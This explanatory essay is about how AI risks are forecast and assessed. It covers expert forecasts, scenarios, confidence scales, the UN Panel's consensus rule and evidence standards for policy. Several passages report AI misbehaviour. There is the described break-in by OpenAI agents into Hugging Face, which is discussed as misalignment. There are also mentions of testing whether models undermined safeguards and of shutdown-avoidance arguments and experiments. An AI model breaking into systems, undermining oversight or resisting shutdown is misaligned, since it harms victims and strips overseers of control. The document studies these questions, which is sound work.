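On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside organisations work within the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on what they are testing, they may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal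 affects its conclusions. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Researchers without such an agreement can usually test only the public product, with its safeguards on. If it refuses to help with an attack, they can't tell whether the underlying model could have helped. With open-weight models, outsiders can remove the safeguards and test freely. Help Net Security quotes an estimate, based on AISI's reporting, that these models are four to six months behind the frontier. On that estimate, independent researchers must wait about that long to study capabilities like those of today's best models without permission, and by then attackers can download the same open-weight models.

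## Forecasts, scenarios and expert judgement

Tests measure models that already exist. A law that a government starts drafting today may take two or three years to come into force, and by then developers will probably have replaced those models several times. People who assess emerging risks therefore have to make judgements about future models and their effects, which they can't yet observe.

Assessments can examine future risks in three main ways. A scenario describes one course events could take, usually without a probability. A forecast gives a probability for an outcome that people can later check. A survey gathers many people's opinions and shows how far they differ. The methods overlap, because a survey can ask its participants for forecasts.

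People can score a forecast once they know the outcome. One common measure, the Brier score, is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. A scenario needs a stated probability before anyone can score it this way.

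### Four scenarios for 2030

The 2026 Report uses four scenarios from the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents them as a baseline for thinking about later developments and their effects.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | How this could happen | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but make errors and need a lot of help | Larger training runs bring little improvement, investment drops or no major new methods appear | Passenger aircraft got faster from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots |
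| Progress slows | They are useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some errors, but struggle to learn new skills | Existing methods still bring gains, but smaller ones, and investors see lower returns | Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | They are expert collaborators that can do many month-long digital tasks under broad direction | Training runs keep growing and developers overcome current limitations | Computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades |
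| Progress accelerates | They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and can revise their own strategic goals | Breakthroughs add to continued growth, and AI contributes more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios differ mostly in how much human help AI needs and how well it learns after its release. Physical work remains a weakness in all four.

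Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but do not say how likely each one is, so equal rows in a table do not mean equal chances. The scenarios are more useful for checking a plan than for judging likelihood. For example, an education ministry could ask whether its new computing course would still make sense in each of them. The UK's Government Office for Science has written its own set for this purpose, and its *AI Scenarios 2030* states that they "are not predictions".

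The slowest scenario, "stall", may already be out of date in one respect. It describes hours-long tasks for 2030, but METR's latest chart shows week-long ones, at least where goals are clear and results can be checked.

Other scenario writers tell one story in much more detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific ones are worth working through even if they are unlikely. Each added detail lowers the chance that the whole story is right. With ten independent details, each 90% likely, that chance is only about 35%.

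### Who makes the forecasts

The 2026 Report also draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions. Since June 2025, FRI has run a panel of AI scientists, industry professionals, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and superforecasters, people who predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

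Bengio and colleagues use several FRI forecasts of AI capability and its effects. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. They also expected regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance to keep self-driving vehicles limited in 2030.

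Participants also estimated the chance that AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These were presumably the superforecasters' estimates, since the experts' median was already 20%.

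METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes the study behind these figures as a pilot with eight experts and ten superforecasters. The median of eight answers is halfway between the fourth and fifth when ranked, so one expert's change of mind could move it noticeably. The gap between 20% and 8% shows that these two groups differed, but it is weak evidence of how experts in general would answer.

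### How good the forecasts have been

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its panel to predict the highest score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

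However, the benchmark's problems change, and FRI cautions that models may score lower on later sets. FRI asked about the best score, so the answer can no longer fall below 33%. A reader noted under the article that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them. By a standard calculation (not FRI's), five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The experts got the question wrong, but the result is weak evidence of how much they underestimated AI's programming ability.

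The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has a longer record from a tournament it held in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. When FRI published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Treated as single forecasts, these figures would have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks.

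Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The groups were therefore not underestimating technology in general, so an official can't correct expert forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians were still no more accurate than extending the trend.

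Extending a trend can also fail if the trend speeds up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster tried to predict the length of the longest programming tasks that AI would, by the end of 2026, complete with a 50% success rate. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case progress had accelerated, but within about a month thought even that was too low.

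FRI's panel had similar trouble with METR's stricter measure, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### 2050 or 2028?

Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI will match skilled professionals, and they don't all define that milestone the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job and cost no more than five times as much as a person. A footnote to the article defines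 AGI differently, as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo belong to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, though it might still need people for nearly everything else.

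| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| FRI experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |

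FRI also asked its panel when most panelists would *agree* that AGI existed, and the experts gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. This implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), and the date by which they would think AGI more likely than not is several years later.

A forecast of how a panel will answer can be mistaken for the probability of an outcome. In another survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what share of the panel would choose each of three progress scenarios as the best match for 2030. Someone who confidently expected an outcome on the border between two scenarios might answer 50% for each, without thinking either had a 50% chance of occurring. FRI revised its report after critics pointed out the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

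In August, AI Futures Project clarified that its forecasts now assume progress will go as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. The forecast dates therefore leave out the effect of government action, which is one of the things policymakers most want to know about.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead now estimate the arrival of the Automated Coder from task lengths, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The last method has a simple version:

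months remaining = d × log₂[(S − 1) / (s − 1)]

Here s is the present speed-up, S is the speed-up at which the Automated Coder arrives, and d is the number of months in which the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are a speed-up of 2 at present and 20 at arrival, with a doubling time of five months. This gives a wait of about 21 months, until roughly May 2028. But based on a METR study, he treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the present speed-up, which moves the date to about April 2030. Some of the higher estimates come from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who he thinks probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

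All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from fully independent methods, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing the assumptions.

Much of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's April forecasts comes from their guesses about how long a task AI must complete 80% of the time before it can replace programmers. Kokotajlo's median was a task that would take a person one year, and Lifland's was one that would take 125 years. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland calculated in a reply to a reader that this difference moves the forecast date from October 2028 to December 2029. No existing test could show which guess is better.

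Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement between Halstead and FRI's panel. Halstead thinks it quite unlikely that AI would take five years or more after the Automated Coder to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His figures imply that such AI is more likely than not by 2035, if nothing slows progress. FRI's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, a figure that accounts for their doubt that it will arrive this century.

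### From capability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would not be enough to predict harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were easy to predict. For harm to occur, someone has to adopt the technology and, in cases of misuse, intend harm. The victim's defences also have to fail, as does the response that could have limited the damage.

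Suppose an assessor wants to estimate the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cut a city's electricity for a week within the next five years. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: AI can carry out most of such an attack | 60% | 90% |
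| Adoption: a hostile group obtains the AI and learns to use it | 50% | 90% |
| Intent: the group attacks the city's electricity supply | 20% | 60% |
| Defences: the attack gets through | 10% | 50% |
| Response: engineers fail to restore power within a week | 20% | 60% |
| All five steps | 0.12% | 14.6% |

The high estimate for capability is only 1.5 times the low one, but the final estimates differ by a factor of about 120. That range assumes every estimate is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. A range of about tenfold would then be more reasonable. But the errors may not be independent, because an assessor who overestimates a city's defences may well overestimate its engineers too.

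Even if the chance of the capability were known to be exactly 75%, the result would still range from 0.15% to 12.2%, because most of the uncertainty is about people and institutions. Better AI tests would not reduce this uncertainty much, but inspecting the city's electricity network might.

The steps also differ between risks. Hospitals may need three to five years to bring a successful diagnostic system into general use, which delays both its benefits and its effects on jobs. A criminal can use an AI system without regulatory approval or staff training. Gradual harms such as weaker critical thinking can happen without anyone intending them.

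In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert on its panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts also expected reported American cybercrime losses in 2031 to be $46 billion if AI progress is slow, with AI merely a capable assistant, and $70 billion if progress is rapid, with AI able to match or surpass the best humans. Expected losses were only 52% higher under rapid progress, despite the large difference in capability.

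Government responses are also difficult to forecast. The panel's median forecast was a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. FRI did not count this because the models had already been released. The forecast may still prove accurate, but someone who read only how the question resolved would miss an important government intervention.

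### Arguments without data

Some risks have not yet produced events to count, so assessors have to rely partly on theory. One well-known argument about loss of control is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers made this argument long before they could test it on capable AI agents.

An assessment that left out theoretical arguments would miss a new danger until someone had been harmed. Researchers also use theory to decide what to look for. Palisade's shutdown experiments, for example, tested a predicted behaviour.

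But a theoretical argument depends on its premises, and people can argue plausibly for many incompatible futures. Even seeing the predicted behaviour does not prove that the theory explains it correctly, as the effect of clearer instructions on Palisade's results showed. If an assessment gave such an argument the same weight as a large randomised trial, readers could not tell a possible mechanism from a measured effect.

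The dispute is sharpest over the probability of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes and no well-tested theory for calculating the risk. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing them as percentages can make them look more scientific than they are.

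FRI's 2022 tournament supports part of this criticism. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so a government can't simply trust whoever has the best short-term record. Waiting for results won't help much either. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, another gives it 1%, and nothing happens, both will have given that outcome at least a 99% chance.

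One reply is that officials can't avoid judging likelihood. A government that spends nothing on preventing a catastrophe has also made a judgement, even if it never writes down a number. IRGC conceded much the same about emerging risks in general. Stating a probability at least lets others see the judgement and challenge its assumptions.

Comparisons between probabilities may also be more useful than the probabilities themselves. FRI's median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Even if both figures are ten times too high, the risk is still five times as high under rapid progress. For 2030, the same experts' figures were 0.08% and 1%, a ratio of more than 12. But nobody can check these ratios directly, since only one of the two futures will happen.

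The reply is a good reason to state such probabilities openly, but it doesn't make them reliable. An official might reasonably fund more shutdown experiments because of a theoretical argument and a rough 1% estimate. A law requiring a company to withdraw its product would need a better reason, because a mistake would do far more harm and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

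## Combining uneven evidence against a deadline

A team that assesses the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks may have one laboratory trial with 153 novices, a few on-screen experiments that found much larger effects, test results from the companies that sell the models, and forecasts from people who disagree. The team can't combine these into one estimate, as medical reviewers often can with several trials of a drug, because they don't measure the same outcome. It has to judge how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and finish before developers replace the models it is assessing.

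### Which sources get in

The 2025 Report relied partly on research that had not been peer reviewed. Peer review is slow, and waiting for it would often mean describing old models. The contributors tried to compensate by citing only sources they considered high-quality. Signs of quality included an original contribution, accurate use of earlier research, a fair discussion of objections, a clear account of methods and limitations, and influence among other scientists.

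A careful reader can check most of these criteria in an afternoon. Influence is harder to judge because papers take time to become influential, so this criterion favours familiar risks over new ones. None of the criteria requires that anyone has replicated the result.

In the 2025 Report's reference list, an asterisk marks work published by an AI company, or a preprint (a paper released before peer review) at least half of whose authors were affiliated with a for-profit AI company. A study on OpenAI's own website therefore gets an asterisk. The rule does not consider who controlled the evidence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in would not get an asterisk, because METR is a non-profit organisation, even though OpenAI set the scope and supplied the data.

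The UN Panel also cites company documents, such as Anthropic's technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, but does not mark them in this way.

### What developers choose to share

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the law requires some disclosures, but government experts mostly receive "the testing data that developers choose to share". Developers also design most of the safety tests. The Panel writes that without independent assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

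Suppose a developer tests a model for ten dangerous abilities and publishes only the six most reassuring results. Every published figure could be accurate, but the overall picture could still be wrong. Reviewers can't correct this by reading more carefully, because the other four results aren't in the literature. The bias can also go the other way, since a developer might favor alarming results that make its model look powerful. An assessor who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't simply adjust for it.

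Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, suggested a remedy when she presented its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, she wanted official statisticians and independent evaluators to have access to developers' data in a form that protects users' privacy. They could then measure the economic effects of AI, for which forecasts differ by a factor of ten. Developers would also need to record the same things. The Panel notes that developers have no common standard for analysing how people use their models while protecting privacy, so it may not be possible to combine figures from several companies meaningfully.

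Some gaps would remain even with better access to developers. The Panel warns that economic studies of AI are biased towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, so even a well-supported finding can reveal little about informal workers elsewhere, such as street traders in Lagos.

### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC, which assesses climate science, uses standard terms to describe evidence of uneven quality. It rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. It separately rates agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give a level of confidence, from very low to very high.

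Likelihood is a separate scale for how probable an outcome is. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Someone can have very high confidence in a low probability, such as the one-in-six chance that a fair die lands on six.

Neither the 2026 Report nor the Panel's preliminary report sets out such a scale in its account of how it was written. Both use ordinary words instead. Bengio and colleagues write that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%", and readers have to guess what probability "likely" means. The Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which a reader could accept whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 60%.

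Such wording can sound stronger in the news. A Reuters story on the preliminary report, published in The Straits Times as *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, opens by reporting "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". This is true, but there is no such guarantee for nuclear power or air travel either, and the sentence gives no information about how likely such harm is.

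The table applies the IPCC's scheme to four claims. The ratings are illustrative judgements, and neither body has made them.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI to commit fraud | Robust: court cases and many incident reports | High | Very high |
| AI can out-persuade expert humans in text conversations | Medium: four large experiments by one team | Medium | Medium |
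| AI has reduced employment among young workers in exposed jobs | Medium: large payroll records, but the cause is disputed | Low | Low |
| AI makes novices much better at laboratory biology | Limited: one trial with a very wide interval | Low | Low |

Labels like these would help with the Panel's sentence on biological misuse. The Panel writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, and adds that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. On-screen experiments support the claim about expertise much better than the laboratory trial does, but readers can't tell that from the phrase "studies show".

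The Panel cites the contrast between the American and Danish employment studies as evidence that AI "can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments". Danish labour institutions may well matter, but the studies also covered different workers at different times, which could have produced the same contrast within a single country.

A formal scale doesn't prevent such mistakes, and it can cause other misunderstandings. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009) that people read the IPCC's terms as less extreme than intended. But readers who know that "likely" has a definition can look it up.

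### The Panel's consensus rule

Ressa told journalists that the preliminary report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they do not drift towards the most alarming claim, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The National also reported that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

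She also called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The written disclaimer is weaker, describing a "broad consensus" and stating that no member is expected to endorse every point. Some findings may therefore have had dissenters, but readers can't tell which. The rules for the first International AI Safety Report at least let a government's representative record an objection in a footnote.

Ressa presents the rule as a filter against alarmism. The rule should also remove reassuring claims, since the claim that AI will stay controllable would be as contested as the claim that it won't. The result is probably closer to the middle of the members' views than to the lowest level of concern among them.

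The rule also favours claims that members agree on, and agreement is only loosely related to the quality of the evidence. Members may contest a careful new experiment because few people have had time to check it, yet accept an old assumption because nobody thinks to question it. This matters most for emerging risks, where much of the relevant work is new. When members can't agree on a strong sentence, they may settle for a vague one hedged with words like "may".

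Writers can avoid some of this by reporting the disagreement. The 2025 Report's contributors, including Bengio, wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The Panel also reported disagreement in its September brief on loss of control. According to Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, the brief notes that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. Both camps can accept that sentence, but it would be more useful with numbers, because readers can't tell whether the experts split evenly or 39 to one.

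The consensus is at least among scientists, whereas governments negotiate the IPCC's summary. Bengio said in July that the Panel had chosen to keep evidence separate from preferences because the truth "gets distorted" when they mix.

### How quickly conclusions age

The 2025 Report was published eight weeks after work on its text ended in December 2024, and by then it already needed a note on o3. Bengio thought o3's test results could bear on cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use. But nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended work. Without information that could confirm or rule out major new risks, he could only use the note to warn readers that the report's assessments were out of date.

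The 2026 Report used research published before December 2025. How far AI has moved since then depends on the measure. For the length of software task that leading systems can complete, the Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months. If *m* is the number of months since the cut-off and *d* the doubling time in months, task length grows by a factor of

2^(m/d)

| Months since the cut-off | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
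|---|---|---|
| 2 (publication, February 2026) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 9 (start of September 2026) | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 14 (one year after publication) | 11.3 times | 4 times |

Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. According to the table, that would rise to between 73 minutes and nearly two and a half hours after nine months. METR published a result of 3.1 hours, at an 80% success rate, in May 2026, just over five months after the cut-off. If "reliably" refers to the same success rate, task length had already grown about sixfold. One strong model can raise the figure suddenly, and estimates for the strongest models are uncertain, but the table's range doesn't seem too high.

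This affects some conclusions in the 2026 Report more than others. A finding that models can't do something may stop being true with the next release, while a finding that someone has used AI to commit fraud stays true. Findings about people and institutions usually change more slowly, but they do change. For example, the Panel put the employment gap for young American workers at roughly 15% in July, and the researchers put it at 19% in their August update.

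Some evidence is already old when an assessment uses it. Bengio said in July that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, while AI keeps improving. The Danish surveys were at least a year and a half old when the Panel cited them.

The Panel kept its own delay short. Ressa said the members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, which "already feels like a while ago". The short schedule left them less time to check the work.

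### Loss of control after the summer of 2026

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Conclusions about what AI systems cannot yet do are the most likely to become outdated, and within months OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The incident adds evidence about what agents do outside a laboratory. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, is about "capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions", according to its official summary. Researchers call this problem misalignment. The incident makes it harder to dismiss such behaviour as an artefact of contrived experiments.

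The incident is also evidence about safeguards. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the Panel as finding failures in network isolation, the handling of login credentials, monitoring and response. If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. If their failures share a cause, such as a company rushing its work, that could rise to nearly one in ten. One incident can't establish how often safeguards fail, partly because outsiders rarely hear about attempts that a safeguard stopped.

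The incident does not meet the February definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. It also cannot show that Bengio and colleagues' judgement was wrong when they made it, because they were describing the systems of 2025. And it reveals little about whether agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down, because OpenAI noticed the activity only after the attack and so was not trying to stop them at the time.

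An assessor writing in September therefore couldn't simply repeat the February judgement, but the incident wasn't enough to reverse it. In the IPCC's terms, confidence in the old conclusion should fall without confidence in its opposite becoming high. The Panel takes a similar position. It doesn't estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it argues that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will stay in control of more capable ones.

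The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further in its press release. It calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, but also describes a graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals. It concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a lot to conclude from one well-documented incident, even with the wider research the Panel cites.

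Tucker and colleagues reject the emphasis on misalignment altogether. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result and not a failure of the system. They say the Panel moves the blame from the company to the model.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the Panel reads the agents' messages. The brief has a disclaimer that words such as "seek" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, but it also claims that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that such text reflects only which outputs are plausible given the training data and the context.

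The objection about motives is a good one, much the same as Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about research on scheming. But the evidence for the break-in doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the messages, because the agents left traces on Hugging Face's servers. And a model can behave in a way its training produced but its developer didn't want, which is roughly what the Panel means by misalignment. The two sides largely agree about what happened but disagree about whether the remedy should start with training methods or with the company's legal responsibility.

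### Publishing more often

Both bodies have tried to shorten the wait between reports. Bengio and other experts published two Key Updates between the first and second editions of the International AI Safety Report. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risks, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management. A short update can correct the most outdated parts of a long report without revising the whole report.

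The UN Panel's thematic briefs serve a similar purpose. The loss-of-control brief came out about ten weeks after the break-in and less than four weeks after OpenAI and METR published their accounts. The Panel released it as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updated versions at the same address, with the earlier ones listed below, so that readers who return can see what has changed.

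Because the brief was written quickly, it had to rely on the few accounts of the incident itself that were available by September, and these were not fully independent of one another.

Events also influence which subjects get a quick update. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel chose this incident over others. Unlike a gradual loss of critical thinking among schoolchildren, the break-in had a date, a victim and worldwide publicity.

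More frequent publication also can't speed up the research. An eight-week laboratory trial takes eight weeks however quickly someone summarises it.

### How much evidence should governments demand?

Neither body recommends policies, but governments still have to decide what to do with incomplete evidence. At the briefing where the co-chairs presented the preliminary report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait". The co-chairs then declined several invitations to make recommendations.

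Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. Evidence about AI is scarce partly because few rules require anyone to produce it. They therefore want governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study risks, and they list 15 goals for such rules.

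The historical comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. Strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer already existed by the mid-1960s, while the evidence for several frontier risks is still thin. The comparison shows that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes the demand is stalling. The point about scarce evidence holds even without the comparison.

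Rishi Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it. Their proposals include incentives to evaluate models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the 2026 Report.

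Others worry more about governments acting on speculation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li said in early 2025 that AI policy should rest on science and not science fiction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that restricting who may have powerful models could concentrate power and leave society more fragile. But Li and Narayanan are also among Bommasani's co-authors, so people who warn against speculation can still support rules that produce evidence, and the dispute is about restrictions.

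Some arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability of a harm, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss a measure would prevent and *C* the cost of the measure. Judged by expected costs alone, the measure is worthwhile if

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a harm would cause $10 billion in losses. An inspection programme that costs $10 million and prevents a tenth of the loss is worthwhile if the probability of the harm is above 1%. A ban that costs $2 billion and prevents half of the loss is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40%, so it is reasonable to demand much stronger evidence for the ban.

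Now suppose someone estimates the loss at $100 trillion. The ban is then worthwhile at any probability above 0.004%, far below what forecasters can estimate reliably. A large enough imagined loss can justify almost any measure, which is what critics of speculation fear. Their opponents can reply that some losses might really be that large, and that leaving them out amounts to setting *p* at zero.

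Tucker and colleagues want to avoid the calculation. They argue that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action and doesn't depend on a contested account of catastrophe. A court hearing a claim over the Hugging Face break-in would need evidence of what OpenAI did and what damage followed, but no estimate of the chance of human extinction.

The Panel's brief raises three difficulties with liability: proving what caused a loss, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one company to pay. None looks insurmountable for the break-in, where investigators identified the agents, the developer and the victim within weeks. They would be much more serious after an attack with an open-weight model that nobody could trace, or after a disaster that cost more than the developer was worth.
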